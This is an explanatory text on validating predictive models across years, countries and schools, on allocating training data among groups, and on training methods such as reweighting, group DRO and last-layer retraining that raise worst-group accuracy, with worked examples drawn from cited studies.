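To estimate how well a model will predict future outcomes, developers train it on earlier years and test it on later ones. *CAPIRE* (2025) does this with engineering students who started between 2004 and 2019. It first trains a model on students who started by 2010 and tests it on those who started in 2011 or 2012. It then trains one on everyone who started by 2012 and tests it on those who started in 2013 or 2014, and so on.

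*When Administrative Networks Fail* (2025) instead holds out the students from one starting year at a time and trains the model on the rest. It describes this as imitating a model that learns from past students, but for every year except the last, the training data also include later students.

Schools also have to wait for outcomes. Wisconsin's eighth-grade model could be trained only on pupils at least five school years ahead. Training a model on one year's eighth-graders and testing it on the next year's would be too easy a test, because it would use outcomes that wouldn't be known yet when the model was used.

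Haque and Kabir (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Childhood Stunting in Bangladesh*, show how much can change between survey years. They used national health surveys to predict which children under five were stunted, meaning too short for their age. They trained 11 models on 10,410 children from the 2007, 2011 and 2014 surveys, using facts such as the child's age, the mother's height and the family's wealth. They then tested the models on 2,603 other children from the same surveys, and on all the children they had from 2018 and 2022. The results for TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to work with tables, were:

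| | 2007–2014 | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test children | 2,603 | 3,868 | 1,963 |
| Base rate of stunting | 38% | 31% | 23% |
| AUC | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Balanced accuracy | 67.6% | 64.9% | 64.4% |
| True positive rate | 72.6% | 56.2% | 53.1% |
| False positive rate | 37.5% | 26.5% | 24.3% |

The model missed 27% of the stunted children in the earlier surveys and 47% in 2022, although its AUC and balanced accuracy held up fairly well. The small change in AUC means that the model still ranked children almost as well as before, so the main problem seems to be that more stunted children scored below the cut-off. Living conditions may have improved enough for many of them to look like low-risk children from the earlier surveys.

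The gap between groups also reversed, with balanced accuracy higher for urban children in the 2007–2014 test but higher for rural children in both 2018 and 2022. Anyone who had used the first result to decide which children needed a better model would have chosen the wrong group for the later years. Some of this reversal could be chance, since the 2022 data include only 448 stunted children in total.

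The years also differ in who is in the data. Haque and Kabir used only children with complete records, who made up 62% of the survey sample in 2007 but 22% in 2022. The results may partly reflect changes in record-keeping, just as results from a survey day depend on who attended.

### Testing in other countries

Brima, Atemkeng and colleagues (2026), in *Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models*, tested models across places instead of years. They used similar surveys of 68,856 young children in 16 countries to predict anaemia, a shortage of the blood's oxygen-carrying protein. They compared four kinds of model in three tests:

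| Training data | Test data | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Most children from one country | The other children from that country | 0.53 to 0.76 |
| All children from 15 countries | The remaining country | 0.58 to 0.69 |
| All children from one country | Each of the other countries | Mostly 0.55 to 0.72, but as low as 0.40 |

In Guatemala, models trained on about 8,000 local children had AUCs of 0.72 to 0.76. Models trained on nearly 59,000 children from the other countries had AUCs of only 0.68 to 0.69, so seven times as much data did not make up for the lack of local data.

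Leaving out a country does not always lower accuracy. The lowest AUC was 0.53 when models were trained on local data and 0.58 when they were trained on the other 15 countries, so at least one model in one country did better without local data. A model tested this way has no training data from the test country, but it can have much more training data overall.

The third test shows that when a model trained in one country predicts well in another, the reverse may not hold. Models trained in Ghana, Guatemala, Haiti or Bolivia did relatively well elsewhere, while those trained in Armenia or Jordan mostly did poorly. An AUC of 0.40 is worse than guessing. Some countries were hard to predict wherever the training data came from.

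The choice of country mattered far more than the choice of model, and more than most differences between groups within a country. For example, AUCs for boys and girls were broadly similar, although some countries had larger gaps by age or mother's education.

The results within countries may be a little too good because Brima and colleagues split the data by child. The surveys include all the young children of each mother, so siblings could be split between the training and test data. The surveys also took place in different years, from 2008 in Bolivia to 2024 in Malawi. Like schools surveyed on different days, the countries differ in both place and time, so the study can't separate their effects.

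### Why tuning needs its own grouped split

Before training a model, developers choose its settings, such as how strongly to penalise complicated rules. They usually do this by cross-validation, dividing the data into several parts, or folds, and testing each setting on every fold in turn. If they then report the best setting's result, it will overstate the model's accuracy, because that setting probably scored well partly by chance.

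Nested cross-validation avoids this with two layers of splits. For the 12 schools, it would work like this:

1. Leave out one school.
2. Divide the other 11 schools into three folds, keeping each school whole.
3. Compare the settings on these folds and choose the best.
4. Train a model with that setting on all 11 schools and test it once on the school that was left out.
5. Repeat for each of the other schools.

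The second step is easy to get wrong. Suppose that developers leave out whole schools for the final test but tune on random folds of pupils. They compare two settings:

| | Accuracy on random folds | Accuracy at new schools |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible model | 90% | 70% |
| Simple model | 80% | 78% |

The developers will choose the flexible model because it is good at recognising schools. Their final test result of 70% will be correct, but they will have missed a model that would have scored 8 points higher at new schools. Baygin and colleagues therefore recommend grouping in both layers. *EMFE* (2026), which classifies malaria cells, does this by keeping each patient's images together during both tuning and testing.

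The same applies to choosing features, cut-offs and the type of model. Baygin and colleagues give an invented example with 60 cases, random outcomes and 10,000 meaningless features. If the developers use all 60 cases to pick the features that best match the outcomes, and only then split the data, accuracy appears to be 93%. If they pick the features using only each training set, accuracy is 52%, about what guessing would give.

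Haque and Kabir made a milder version of this mistake. They compared 12 sets of features on the 2,603 test children from the earlier surveys, chose the best set, and reported its results on the same children. The decline after 2014 may therefore look slightly larger than it was. They also tuned most of their models by cross-validation within the pooled 2007–2014 data, which favours settings that work well in familiar years. They could instead have trained on 2007 and 2011, tuned on 2014, and kept 2018 and 2022 for the final test.

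Nested cross-validation takes more computing. With 12 schools, three inner folds and 20 settings, developers have to train 12 × (3 × 20 + 1) = 732 models. The chosen setting can also differ between outer folds. In an example from *bioLeak* (2026), a software package for detecting leakage, the data contained no real pattern, and the chosen penalties in the three outer folds were 0.93, 0.84 and 0.003. When the choice varies this much, developers should try fewer settings or collect data from more schools.

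## How many training examples should come from each group?

Collecting more examples takes time and money, so developers must choose which groups to collect them from. They could match each group's share of the population or collect equal numbers from every group. Often neither allocation is best, and for some groups the allocation hardly matters.

Targeted data collection can work. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) reports that after the 2018 Gender Shades study exposed gaps in commercial facial recognition, companies collected more data to reduce errors for the affected groups, and overall accuracy often rose too.

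### How a group's error depends on its examples

Rolf and colleagues model the error in a group g with a simple law:

error in g ≈ σ_g² × n_g^(−p) + τ_g² × n^(−q) + δ_g

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the number from all groups together. The other symbols are constants that developers estimate from data.

- **σ_g² × n_g^(−p)** is the error that only the group's own examples can reduce.
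- **τ_g² × n^(−q)** is the error that examples from any group can reduce.
- **δ_g** is the error that remains however much data there is.

Suppose that an hour of study raises test scores by the same amount in two schools, but pupils in one school start ten points higher. A model can learn the effect of studying from pupils at both schools, but it can learn a school's starting level only from that school's own pupils. Rolf and colleagues prove that in a linear model of this kind, the error from a group's starting level shrinks in proportion to 1/n_g, where n_g is the number of training examples from that group, while the error from the shared effect shrinks as the total number of examples, n, grows.

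If developers train a separate model for each school, examples from other schools don't affect that school's model, so τ is zero. If the school makes no difference to the prediction, and the model reflects this, σ is zero and it doesn't matter which school the examples come from.

The exponent p determines how many more examples an improvement requires. Halving the group-specific part of the error takes twice as many examples from the group if p is 1, four times as many if p is 0.5, and 32 times as many if p is 0.2.

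### The allocation with the lowest overall error

Overall error weights each group's error by γ_g, the group's share of the population. If the total number of examples is fixed, the allocation affects only the group-specific part of the error. One more example from group g then lowers overall error by an amount proportional to γ_g σ_g² / n_g^(p+1). At the best allocation this benefit is the same for every group, since otherwise developers could gain by swapping an example from one group for an example from another. Each group's share of the training data, α_g, must therefore satisfy:

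α_g is proportional to (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1))

With equal σ and p = 1, the shares are proportional to the square roots of the population shares. A school with 10% of the pupils should supply √0.1 / (√0.1 + √0.9) = 25% of the data. Suppose that developers collect 1,000 examples and that the group-specific error is 1,000/n_g percentage points:

| Small school's share of the data | Error in the small school | Error in the large school | Overall |
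|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 points | 1.1 points | 2.0 points |
| 25% | 4 points | 1.3 points | 1.6 points |
| 50% | 2 points | 2 points | 2.0 points |

Training on 250 of the small school's pupils instead of 100 cuts that school's error by 6 points and raises the large school's by only 0.2. Even developers who care only about overall accuracy should therefore over-represent the small school. Developers who want the lowest error in the worst-served school should collect equal numbers from each school, which here raises overall error by 0.4 points.

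For the four schools in the first example, with 70%, 20%, 8% and 2% of the pupils, the formula gives 49%, 26%, 17% and 8% of the data.

These shares depend heavily on σ being equal for the two schools. If the small school's σ² were nine times the large school's, because its pupils were much harder to learn about, an even split would give the lowest overall error. If it were one ninth of the large school's, the small school should supply 10% of the examples. Developers rarely know σ in advance, so they have to estimate it.

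### What happened on five data sets

Rolf and colleagues tested the law by fixing the total number of examples and varying the two groups' shares from 0% to 100%:

| Data | Prediction | Groups | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | Moves by air or land | Animals, vehicles | 10,000 |
| Skin lesions | Malignant or benign | Patients 55 and over, under 55 | 4,092 |
| Book reviews | Star rating | History, fantasy | 50,000 |
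| Online courses | Earns a certificate | At most secondary education, more than secondary | 3,897 |
| Census records | Income above $50,000 | Women, men | 10,771 |

Overall error changed little across a wide middle range of allocations, although the errors in individual groups could change considerably. Developers can therefore favour the worst-served group with little increase in overall error. Overall error rose sharply only near the extremes. For photographs, this happened when pictures of animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the data, and for skin lesions, when images from older patients made up less than 20%. Reweighting the existing examples also helped most near the extremes, but less than a better allocation did.

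Groups differed greatly in how much examples from other groups improved the model's accuracy on them. By the fitted law, increasing the number of animal photographs from 1,000 to 5,000 would cut the error on animals from about 14% to 7%, while photographs of vehicles would contribute almost nothing. In the online courses, the total number of learners mattered more than the number from each group. With the total held at 3,897, increasing the number of learners with at most secondary education from 100 to about 1,950 would raise the AUC for that group only from about 0.994 to 0.995.

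In both the census and the course data, when a group's share of the training data became very small, its error generally rose more steeply if the model used demographic features identifying group membership than if it did not. This is probably because the model had so few examples from which to learn what was specific to that group.

More data can even make a model's predictions worse, which the law doesn't account for. One of the studies in the full skin lesion collection supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images. All its lesions were benign, and many of its photographs contain coloured dots that make them easy to recognise. Leaving this study out of training raised the AUC on the other studies' images from 0.890 to 0.905.

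### Using a pilot sample to choose the allocation

Developers could collect a small sample, fit the law to it, and use the result to plan a larger collection. Rolf and colleagues simulated this with book reviews. They drew 2,500 reviews from each genre, trained models on subsets of various sizes, and fitted the law to the errors. They then chose the allocation with the lowest predicted error in the worse-served genre and used it to draw new training sets of 5,000 to 40,000 reviews.

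Over ten repetitions, setting each genre's share from a pilot sample gave a lower average error in the worse-served genre than either equal numbers or population shares, and overall error was no higher. But the recommended shares varied widely between pilot samples. For one genre, they ranged from 0.02% to 4% of a new set of 5,000 reviews, and from 0.002% to 82% of a set of 40,000.

Suppose a school's error is 30% with 25 training pupils, 24% with 50 and 20% with 100. Each doubling reduces the error by two thirds as much as the one before, so the law predicts 17.3% with 200 pupils, 14.4% with 800, and a floor of 12%. If the error with 100 pupils had been 19%, the law would predict 14.8% with 200, 8.5% with 800, and eventually zero. A one-point difference could easily be due to chance, and its effect on the forecast grows with every doubling.

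Rolf and colleagues therefore advise using the recommended allocation as one signal among many, especially if the new sample will be much larger than the pilot. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* ran into the same problem with chest X-rays of men and women. One fitted constant was 3,137, with a standard deviation of 13,746. The groups' shares barely affected accuracy, so there was no curve for the law to fit.

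### When a group's share hardly matters

Instead of a curve, *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* fitted straight lines. It took networks that had already learned a task from a random sample and trained them further on 11 data sets of equal size, in which a group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The slope is the change in the group's balanced accuracy between those two extremes, and it ranged from 0 to 0.14, or 14 percentage points. These are some of the results when the whole network was open to change, averaged over the two groups in each pair:

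| Data | Groups | Change in accuracy from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Source of the images | 12.9 points |
| Skin lesions | Men, women | 5.8 points |
| Online comments | Mention sexual orientation or not | 9.4 points |
| Online comments | Before or after 2017 | 1.3 points |
| Chest X-rays | Front or side view | 3.4 points |
| Chest X-rays | Men, women | 0.4 points |
| Chest X-rays | White, non-White | −0.3 points |

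The effects of sex and race on the chest X-ray results are too small to distinguish from chance, since random groups had slopes between −1.0 and 0.8 points. Error changed about twice as fast when a group's share of the training data was near 0% or 100% as it did on average, which fits the finding by Rolf and colleagues that having at least some examples from each group matters most.

The effects were also much smaller when only the network's final layer was retrained, and error changed up to ten times as steeply when the networks learned from scratch. A school that trains its own model from scratch therefore has more reason to worry about allocation than one that adapts an existing network.

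The paper explains the differences by latent separation. A network converts each case into a list of numbers, called a representation, and its final layer makes the prediction from those numbers. If cases with the same outcome have similar representations in two groups, a rule learned from one group will also work for the other. If their representations are far apart, the network needs examples from both groups.

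In one experiment, a network classified red and green handwritten digits as even or odd. Colour is irrelevant to this task, so a network trained further on red digits alone did just as well on green ones. But a network can't learn that 7 is odd from examples of 1 and 3, and when the training data included fewer digits from the upper half of the range, accuracy on those digits fell sharply. The representations of high and low digits were about twice as far apart as those of red and green ones.

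The paper measures separation by total variation distance, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose two classifiers use the same fixed representation, their training data differ only in the groups' shares, and the distance between the groups is at most ε among cases with the same outcome. The paper proves that a group's balanced accuracy can then differ between the two classifiers by at most 2ε plus the difference in their overall balanced accuracy. For example, if the distance is 0.03 and overall balanced accuracy differs by 1 point, no group's balanced accuracy can differ by more than 7 points.

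The theorem sets only an upper limit, so it doesn't imply that allocation matters for groups that are far apart. It is also hard to apply. It requires the distance between full representations, but the experiments measured the distance for each number in the representation separately and took the average, which can be much smaller. Small samples, on the other hand, inflate the estimates. On the skin lesion data, which had only 1,000 test images, even random groups appeared to be more than 0.25 apart, so the theorem's limit on the difference in accuracy was more than 50 points.

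The experimental evidence is stronger. The separation between groups' representations was correlated with the effect of allocation in all three real data sets, including when the networks were trained from scratch, though each data set had only four to ten pairs of real groups. In two large networks pretrained on chest X-rays, balancing the data by view or type of scanner raised accuracy by about 3 points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect. Adding a penalty that brought the groups' representations closer together removed the effect of allocation. The penalty also lowered overall accuracy from 79% to 74%, so it is more useful for testing the explanation than as a remedy.

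The usual explanations sometimes hold. In the online comments, the groups for which the original network was least accurate tended to gain most from a larger share of the training data, but this wasn't so in the skin lesion data. Low accuracy for a group is therefore a reason to test whether more examples would help, though it doesn't guarantee that they will.

### Unbalanced data that work as well as balanced data

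When a shortcut causes the gap, each relevant group combines an outcome with another attribute, such as waterbirds on land. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask whether the four groups in such a problem need equal numbers of training examples. They calculated the accuracy of the best linear classifier for each of 117,649 allocations, assuming that the features follow bell curves and the test set is balanced. Equal numbers gave an accuracy of 0.921. A tenth of the allocations reached at least 0.918, and many of these were far from balanced.

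Some unbalanced allocations are exactly as good as equal numbers in this model. Suppose that a school surveys pupils on Monday and Friday:

| | Dropouts, Monday | Dropouts, Friday | Others, Monday | Others, Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Equally good | 45% | 5% | 45% | 5% |
| Worse | 5% | 45% | 45% | 5% |

In the middle row, pupils surveyed on Friday make up a tenth of the dropouts and a tenth of the others. The survey day therefore doesn't help predict who will drop out, and the best classifier ignores it, just as it would with balanced data. In the last row, nine tenths of the dropouts answered on Friday, so a classifier may use the day as a shortcut for predicting who will drop out.

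This calculation effectively assumes unlimited data, so it covers shortcuts but not the chance errors that come from having too few examples, which the law by Rolf and colleagues is mainly about. If the model also needed a separate rule for Friday pupils, 5% might not be enough to learn it.

Pan and colleagues also calculate how to change the group proportions in an existing dataset. They train one model and use its accuracy in each of the four groups to estimate how easily it can detect the outcome and the other attribute. From these estimates, they calculate which small change in the proportions would raise the average of the four accuracies fastest. In one version of Waterbirds, only 13% of the images showed the rarer kind of bird, and the same background appeared behind 98% of the rarer kind and 82% of the other. The method's target was nearly equal numbers of each kind, with that background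 behind 87% of one and 89% of the other. The two smallest groups would still each supply only about 6% of the images.

They compared this method with moving straight towards equal numbers from each group, from three starting allocations on each of four data sets. Partway through the process, after the same number of steps, their method had the higher worst-group accuracy in all 12 comparisons, by 1 to 12 percentage points. They had chosen starting points where their theory predicted a large difference, so the typical benefit is probably smaller. The method needs a label for the attribute and gets harder to calculate as the number of attributes grows.

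### When balancing only lowers the better result

A study of poverty in Ghana shows how balancing the training data can narrow the accuracy gap between groups without improving predictions for either. Goodman, Nolan and colleagues (2025), in *Equitable AI*, used satellite images and other geographical data to predict the average wealth of households in small survey areas. They trained separate models for households headed by men and by women. The R² was 0.85 for the men's model and 0.75 for the women's.

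The survey covered 8,008 households headed by men and 3,827 headed by women. To test whether this imbalance caused the accuracy gap, Goodman and colleagues randomly dropped households until each area had equal numbers of both. The gap shrank by about half, but mainly because the men's model got about 6% worse, while the women's model barely changed.

Each survey area counted as one training example, and there were 427 areas with households headed by men and 421 with households headed by women. The women's model had almost as many examples, but each was an average over about nine households instead of 19. Those averages were noisier in both training and testing, so some of the accuracy gap may reflect a less reliable test. Visiting more households headed by women in the same areas would address this problem better than adding new areas with only a few such households in each.

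The rest of the gap remains unexplained. One possible cause, which more data would not correct, is the wealth index. It weights each possession based on the whole sample, and men head two thirds of the households in that sample. The index put 25% of the households headed by women in a higher wealth bracket than an index based on those households alone did.

### Deciding whether to collect more

Developers can find out a good deal from the data they already have:

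1. **Check the gap and the records.** Confirm that chance is an unlikely explanation, and that the group's labels and features are as accurate as everyone else's.
2. **Remove some of the group's examples.** Retrain with a half and a quarter of them, keep all other examples, and repeat with different random selections. If the group's error rises clearly as its examples disappear, more would probably help.
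3. **Remove other groups' examples.** If the group's error falls when one school or study is left out, adding more data from that source could make matters worse.
4. **Compare representations.** With a pretrained network, measure how far apart it places the groups, and include some random groups for comparison. Groups that are no further apart than random ones are a low priority.
5. **Choose a modest target.** The square-root rule is a reasonable start if the aim is overall accuracy, and equal numbers if it is worst-group accuracy. Forecast the effect of the next doubling, not the next five.
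6. **Collect in rounds.** Set aside some of the new examples for testing, retrain, and decide again. Rolf and colleagues cite research in which repeatedly collecting data from the worst-served group raised worst-group accuracy.

A group's average error can also level off while predictions for individuals remain imprecise. Whittle, Riley and colleagues (2026) point out in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* that existing sample size guidelines for models with numerical outcomes are designed to prevent overfitting and get population-level figures right, but don't address how precise each prediction is. Very uncertain predictions can make a model less useful and less fair. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) cover yes-or-no outcomes in an earlier part of the same series.

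*A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* recommends comparing many sample sizes with a quick approximation and then checking a few of them by full simulation. The approximation is least reliable when there are few people, few cases with the outcome, or many features relative to the number of those cases. Small groups often have all of these problems, so developers should use full simulation for them.

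### The burden on small groups

If a school with 10% of the pupils supplies 25% of the data, each of its pupils is three times as likely to be surveyed as a pupil elsewhere. The smallest of the four schools has only 20 pupils, but under the formula it must supply about 83 of every 1,000 examples. Developers would have to either survey the same pupils repeatedly, which adds less information than surveying new ones, or use data from earlier cohorts or similar schools.

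Rolf and colleagues warn that collecting extra data from a particular group can lead to excessive surveillance or be done without the group's consent. A pupil from a very small group is also easier to identify in the data. Schools should ask whether the pupils who provide the extra data will benefit from the model, and let families refuse without losing access to help.

The opposite risk is that developers use the evidence on unbalanced data as an excuse to neglect small groups. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* and Pan and colleagues both warn against this. A group's accuracy may be too low even if allocation has little effect on it, and developers still need enough examples from the group to test it.

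If a group seems to need far more than its population share of the training examples, Rolf and colleagues suggest asking why. The features or the model may suit the majority better. In that case, measuring something more relevant to the small group could improve accuracy for that group more than collecting more examples from it.

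## Which training methods raise accuracy for the worst-served group?

Developers can't always collect more data, but they can change how training uses the data they have. The main methods differ in what they change and in how many examples need a group label, which is a record of the group an example belongs to:

| Method | What changes | Where developers need group labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting and resampling | Examples from small groups count for more | All training data |
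| Group DRO | Groups with high error count for more | All training data |
| Just Train Twice | Examples that a first model got wrong count for more | Validation data |
| Last-layer retraining | A network's final step is refitted on better-balanced data | A small held-out set |

Validation data are examples that developers set aside for choosing between versions of a model.

### Reweighting and resampling

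Ordinary training minimises the average error over all examples, so large groups dominate. Reweighting by inverse group size minimises the unweighted mean of the groups' average errors instead. With N examples and G groups, each example from a group of size n_g gets this weight:

weight = N / (G × n_g)

Resampling has a similar effect. Oversampling repeats examples from the small groups, and undersampling drops examples from the large ones.

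The choice of groups matters a great deal. Suppose that 1,000 pupils took a survey, most of them on Monday and the rest at a Friday catch-up session:

| | Pupils | Weight if groups are days | Weight if groups combine day and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropouts, Friday | 60 | 5 | 4.2 |
| Others, Friday | 40 | 5 | 6.3 |
| Dropouts, Monday | 40 | 0.56 | 6.3 |
| Others, Monday | 860 | 0.56 | 0.29 |

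Weighting by day makes Friday count as much as Monday, but 60% of Friday pupils are still dropouts, compared with 4% of Monday pupils, so a model can still use the day as a shortcut. Weighting by day and outcome gives all four combinations of the two the same total weight, so the day no longer predicts who will drop out. Most research on shortcuts defines groups this way, by both the shortcut feature and the outcome.

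Undersampling would leave only 160 of the 1,000 pupils, 40 from each group. Oversampling would keep everyone but repeat each pupil in the two smallest groups 21 or 22 times. Either way, dropouts would make up half of the balanced data instead of 10%, so the model's risk scores would be too high until developers corrected them.

Developers who have no group labels can still balance the classes by discarding examples from the larger one, but this undersampling can make a small group even smaller. The Waterbirds training set has 3,682 images of landbirds and 1,113 of waterbirds. Cutting the landbird images to 1,113 at random would leave about 56 of the 184 that show landbirds on water. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that undersampling by class hurt worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, while undersampling by group worked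 well.

### Resampling intersecting groups

Combining several characteristics produces many groups, and forcing all of them to the same size would distort the data badly. Lin, Gupta and Jagadish (2024), in *Mitigating Subgroup Unfairness in Machine Learning Classifiers*, change only the groups whose outcomes look out of line with those of similar groups:

1. For each combination of characteristics with more than 30 cases, divide the number of positive cases by the number of negative ones.
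2. Calculate the same ratio for the neighbouring groups, which differ in one characteristic.
3. If the two ratios differ by more than a chosen threshold, resample the group until they match.
4. Repeat this for broader groups, since each change also affects the groups that overlap with it.

The main example uses the records of American defendants from the COMPAS dispute. Among those aged 25 to 45 with more than three earlier offences, 882 reoffended and 397 did not, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio in the neighbouring groups was 0.64. Developers could match that lower ratio by adding 984 copies of records of people who did not reoffend, or by removing the records of about 630 who did. The best results overall came from removing 384 records of people who reoffended and copying 384 of people who did not, choosing borderline cases for both.

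The method looks for unusual outcomes, not for groups that are merely small. Lin and colleagues compared it with an earlier method that adds cases to groups with too few. These are some of their results for predicting income from census data, with groups based on race and gender:

| Change to the training data | Unfairness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0210 | 81.3% |
| Add cases to groups with too few | 0.0218 | 81.5% |
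| Resample groups with unusual outcomes | 0.0055 | 79.3% |
| Reweight until every group has the same outcome ratio | 0 | 80.2% |

Unfairness here is the largest difference between a group's error rate and the overall rate, multiplied by the size of the group. Adding cases to small groups did not reduce it. Plain reweighting did best in this test, although Lin and colleagues found their own method better when they used more characteristics.

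Resampling treats a group's unusual outcome ratio as a flaw in how the data were collected, but the ratio is often real. People with many earlier offences, for example, may in fact reoffend more often. If so, a model trained on the resampled records will produce fewer false positives for them partly because it underestimates their risk. The same would happen with pupils at a school with a high dropout rate. Developers should therefore check whether a group's outcome ratio is real before resampling it.

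### Group DRO

Reweighting sets the weights in advance according to size, but the smallest group isn't always the worst served. Group DRO changes the weights during training according to each group's loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Its aim is to find the model for which the highest group loss is as low as possible:

minimise over models: max over groups of (average loss in the group)

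Optimising only the worst group at each step would make training unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues use gradual updates:

1. Calculate the average loss in each group.
2. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × its loss), where η controls how fast the weights change.
3. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the model by a small step that reduces the weighted sum of the group losses (a gradient step).
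5. Repeat with the new model and the new weights.

Here is one round for a School A with 900 pupils and a School B with 100, with η = 1:

| | School A | School B |
|---|---|---|
| Old weight | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Loss | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| exp(η × loss) | 1.22 | 2.23 |
| Old weight × exp(η × loss) | 0.61 | 1.11 |
| New weight | 0.35 | 0.65 |

Suppose the model has a single adjustable number, and raising it increases School A's loss at a rate of 0.3 per unit and reduces School B's at a rate of 0.5. The weighted loss then changes at a rate of 0.35 × 0.3 − 0.65 × 0.5 = −0.22, so training raises the number, by 0.022 if the step size is 0.1. School A's loss rises to about 0.207 and School B's falls to about 0.789.

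Ordinary training would weight the schools by size, giving 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.5 = +0.22, so it would lower the number and make School B's predictions worse.

In practice the weights usually move more slowly. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, set η to 0.1, which would change the weights in this example only to 0.485 and 0.515. School B's weight keeps growing as long as it stays behind, and the weights move back if School A falls behind.

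In the earlier example of two schools with different absence cut-offs, every cut-off from 10 to 20 would be equally good under reweighting, whereas group DRO would give 15.

Small groups tend to do worse on new data than on the training data, and group DRO can also adjust for this. Developers add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size in the training data and C is a constant they choose. Kim and colleagues used C = 5, which would add 0.67 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.08 for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

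### Why weights can lose their effect in large networks

A large network can fit every training example and still fail on new cases from a small group, as the Waterbirds network did. Each group's training loss is then close to zero, so multiplying a small group's loss by five changes almost nothing. Group DRO has the same problem because it minimizes the highest group loss, which is also close to zero.

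In an extreme example from *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) trained a network to tell whether a small square in an image was dark or bright. In 98% of the training images, the background indicated the correct answer. The network classified all 800 training images correctly, including the eight in each of the two smallest groups, but its worst-group accuracy on new images was 1.8%.

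Geometry also helps explain why weights can have little effect on simple classifiers. Suppose a straight line can perfectly separate the dropouts from the other pupils. Research that Hill and colleagues cite shows that standard training eventually approaches the line with the widest possible margin on both sides. Only the positions of the nearest pupils determine this line, so counting a pupil five times doesn't move it. But training approaches it very slowly. Hill and colleagues trained the last layer of several networks for ten times the usual number of steps and still did not reach the widest margin. Weights can therefore make a difference if training stops early.

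Two common remedies are early stopping and stronger regularisation. The regularisation is usually a penalty on large parameter values, which makes it harder for the network to memorise individual examples. The losses in the difficult groups then stay above zero, and group DRO can push the model towards features that work for those groups.

Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO needed a strong L2 penalty or early stopping to work well in large networks. With such remedies, it raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on bird images (Waterbirds), celebrity photographs and sentence pairs, and average accuracy stayed high. A strong penalty was not enough without group DRO, and adding one to ordinary training lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

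Reweighting can lower accuracy for the worst-served group if training goes on too long. Hill and colleagues balanced the groups by oversampling or by weighting, and on two of their four data sets both methods made worst-group accuracy fall sharply during training. Undersampling avoided this, although it used far less data.

### Choosing the model by its worst group

Training produces many versions of a model, since developers can stop at different times and try different penalties. Suppose one version is 91% accurate overall and 74% accurate in its worst group, while a later version scores 95% and 52%. Developers who choose by overall accuracy would pick the later version and lose much of the worst-group accuracy gained with group DRO. They should instead keep the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation data.

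Choosing between versions of a model by their accuracy on the worst-served group is reliable only if the validation data include enough examples from that group. The Waterbirds dataset has 133 validation images of waterbirds on land, so at 85% accuracy the margin of error for that group is about 6 points. A difference of a point or two between versions could easily be due to chance.

In most of Delzer and Bender's tests, the smallest group had just two validation images, so its accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Delzer and Bender therefore chose models by the unweighted mean of the group accuracies rather than the worst group's accuracy, but those two images still counted for a quarter or more of the result. On one task, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 4.8% with the correct group labels and 40.8% with error-prone labels from an automatic method. They think unreliable model selection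 is the most likely reason for such odd results.

As with any tuning, developers still need separate test data for the final figure.

### Upweighting a first model's mistakes

Just Train Twice doesn't need group labels for the training data. It uses a first model's mistakes to find the examples that ordinary training neglects:

1. Train a deliberately weak model in the ordinary way.
2. List the training examples it gets wrong.
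3. Train a new model in which each of these examples counts several times.

In the survey example, a weak model might predict that everyone who answered on Friday will drop out and everyone who answered on Monday will stay. This shortcut fails for 40 Friday pupils who stay and 40 Monday pupils who drop out. If each of these 80 pupils counts six times, dropouts make up 20% of the weighted Friday total and 22% of the weighted Monday total. The day is then almost useless for predicting the outcome, even though nobody supplied the training method with each pupil's response day.

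But the multiplier has to be about right. If each mistake counts 20 times, dropouts make up 7% of the Friday total and 48% of the Monday total, so the new model could learn the opposite shortcut. Developers usually choose the multiplier that gives the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation data, so they need group labels for that data.

This method also depends on which training examples the first model gets wrong. If it memorises the training data, there are no mistakes to upweight. If some recorded outcomes are wrong, the first model's predictions may not match them, and the second model will then be trained with extra weight on those incorrect records. A school that records dropouts as transfers should fix its records before using this method.

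### Retraining only the last layer

Last-layer retraining assumes that an ordinary network has already learned useful features but combines them badly. For example, a network might detect both falling attendance and the survey day, and rely mostly on the day. Developers can correct this cheaply:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Keep everything except the final layer.
3. Fit a new final layer on held-out examples that the network has not seen.

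The best-known version, deep feature reweighting, trains a new final layer on equal numbers of held-out examples from every group. Its main limitation is that the size of the smallest group determines how many examples developers can use. If there are four groups and the smallest has 10 held-out pupils, the new layer must be trained on only 40 pupils.

Surprisingly, earlier research had found that last-layer retraining could help even when the held-out data seemed as unbalanced as the training data. Some researchers called this a "free lunch", and Hill and colleagues set out to explain it.

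They first suspected that ordinary training gives all examples with the same outcome nearly the same representation, which would mostly reflect the largest groups. Held-out examples would have more varied representations, so a new layer could separate them better. But they found little sign that training made representations so similar, even in networks they trained more than three times as long as usual.

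They then varied the size of the small groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the large ones, in both the original training data and the held-out data, while keeping the total number of examples constant. Retraining clearly beat ordinary training only when the held-out data were better balanced than the original training data. When the held-out data were less balanced, retraining tended to do worse.

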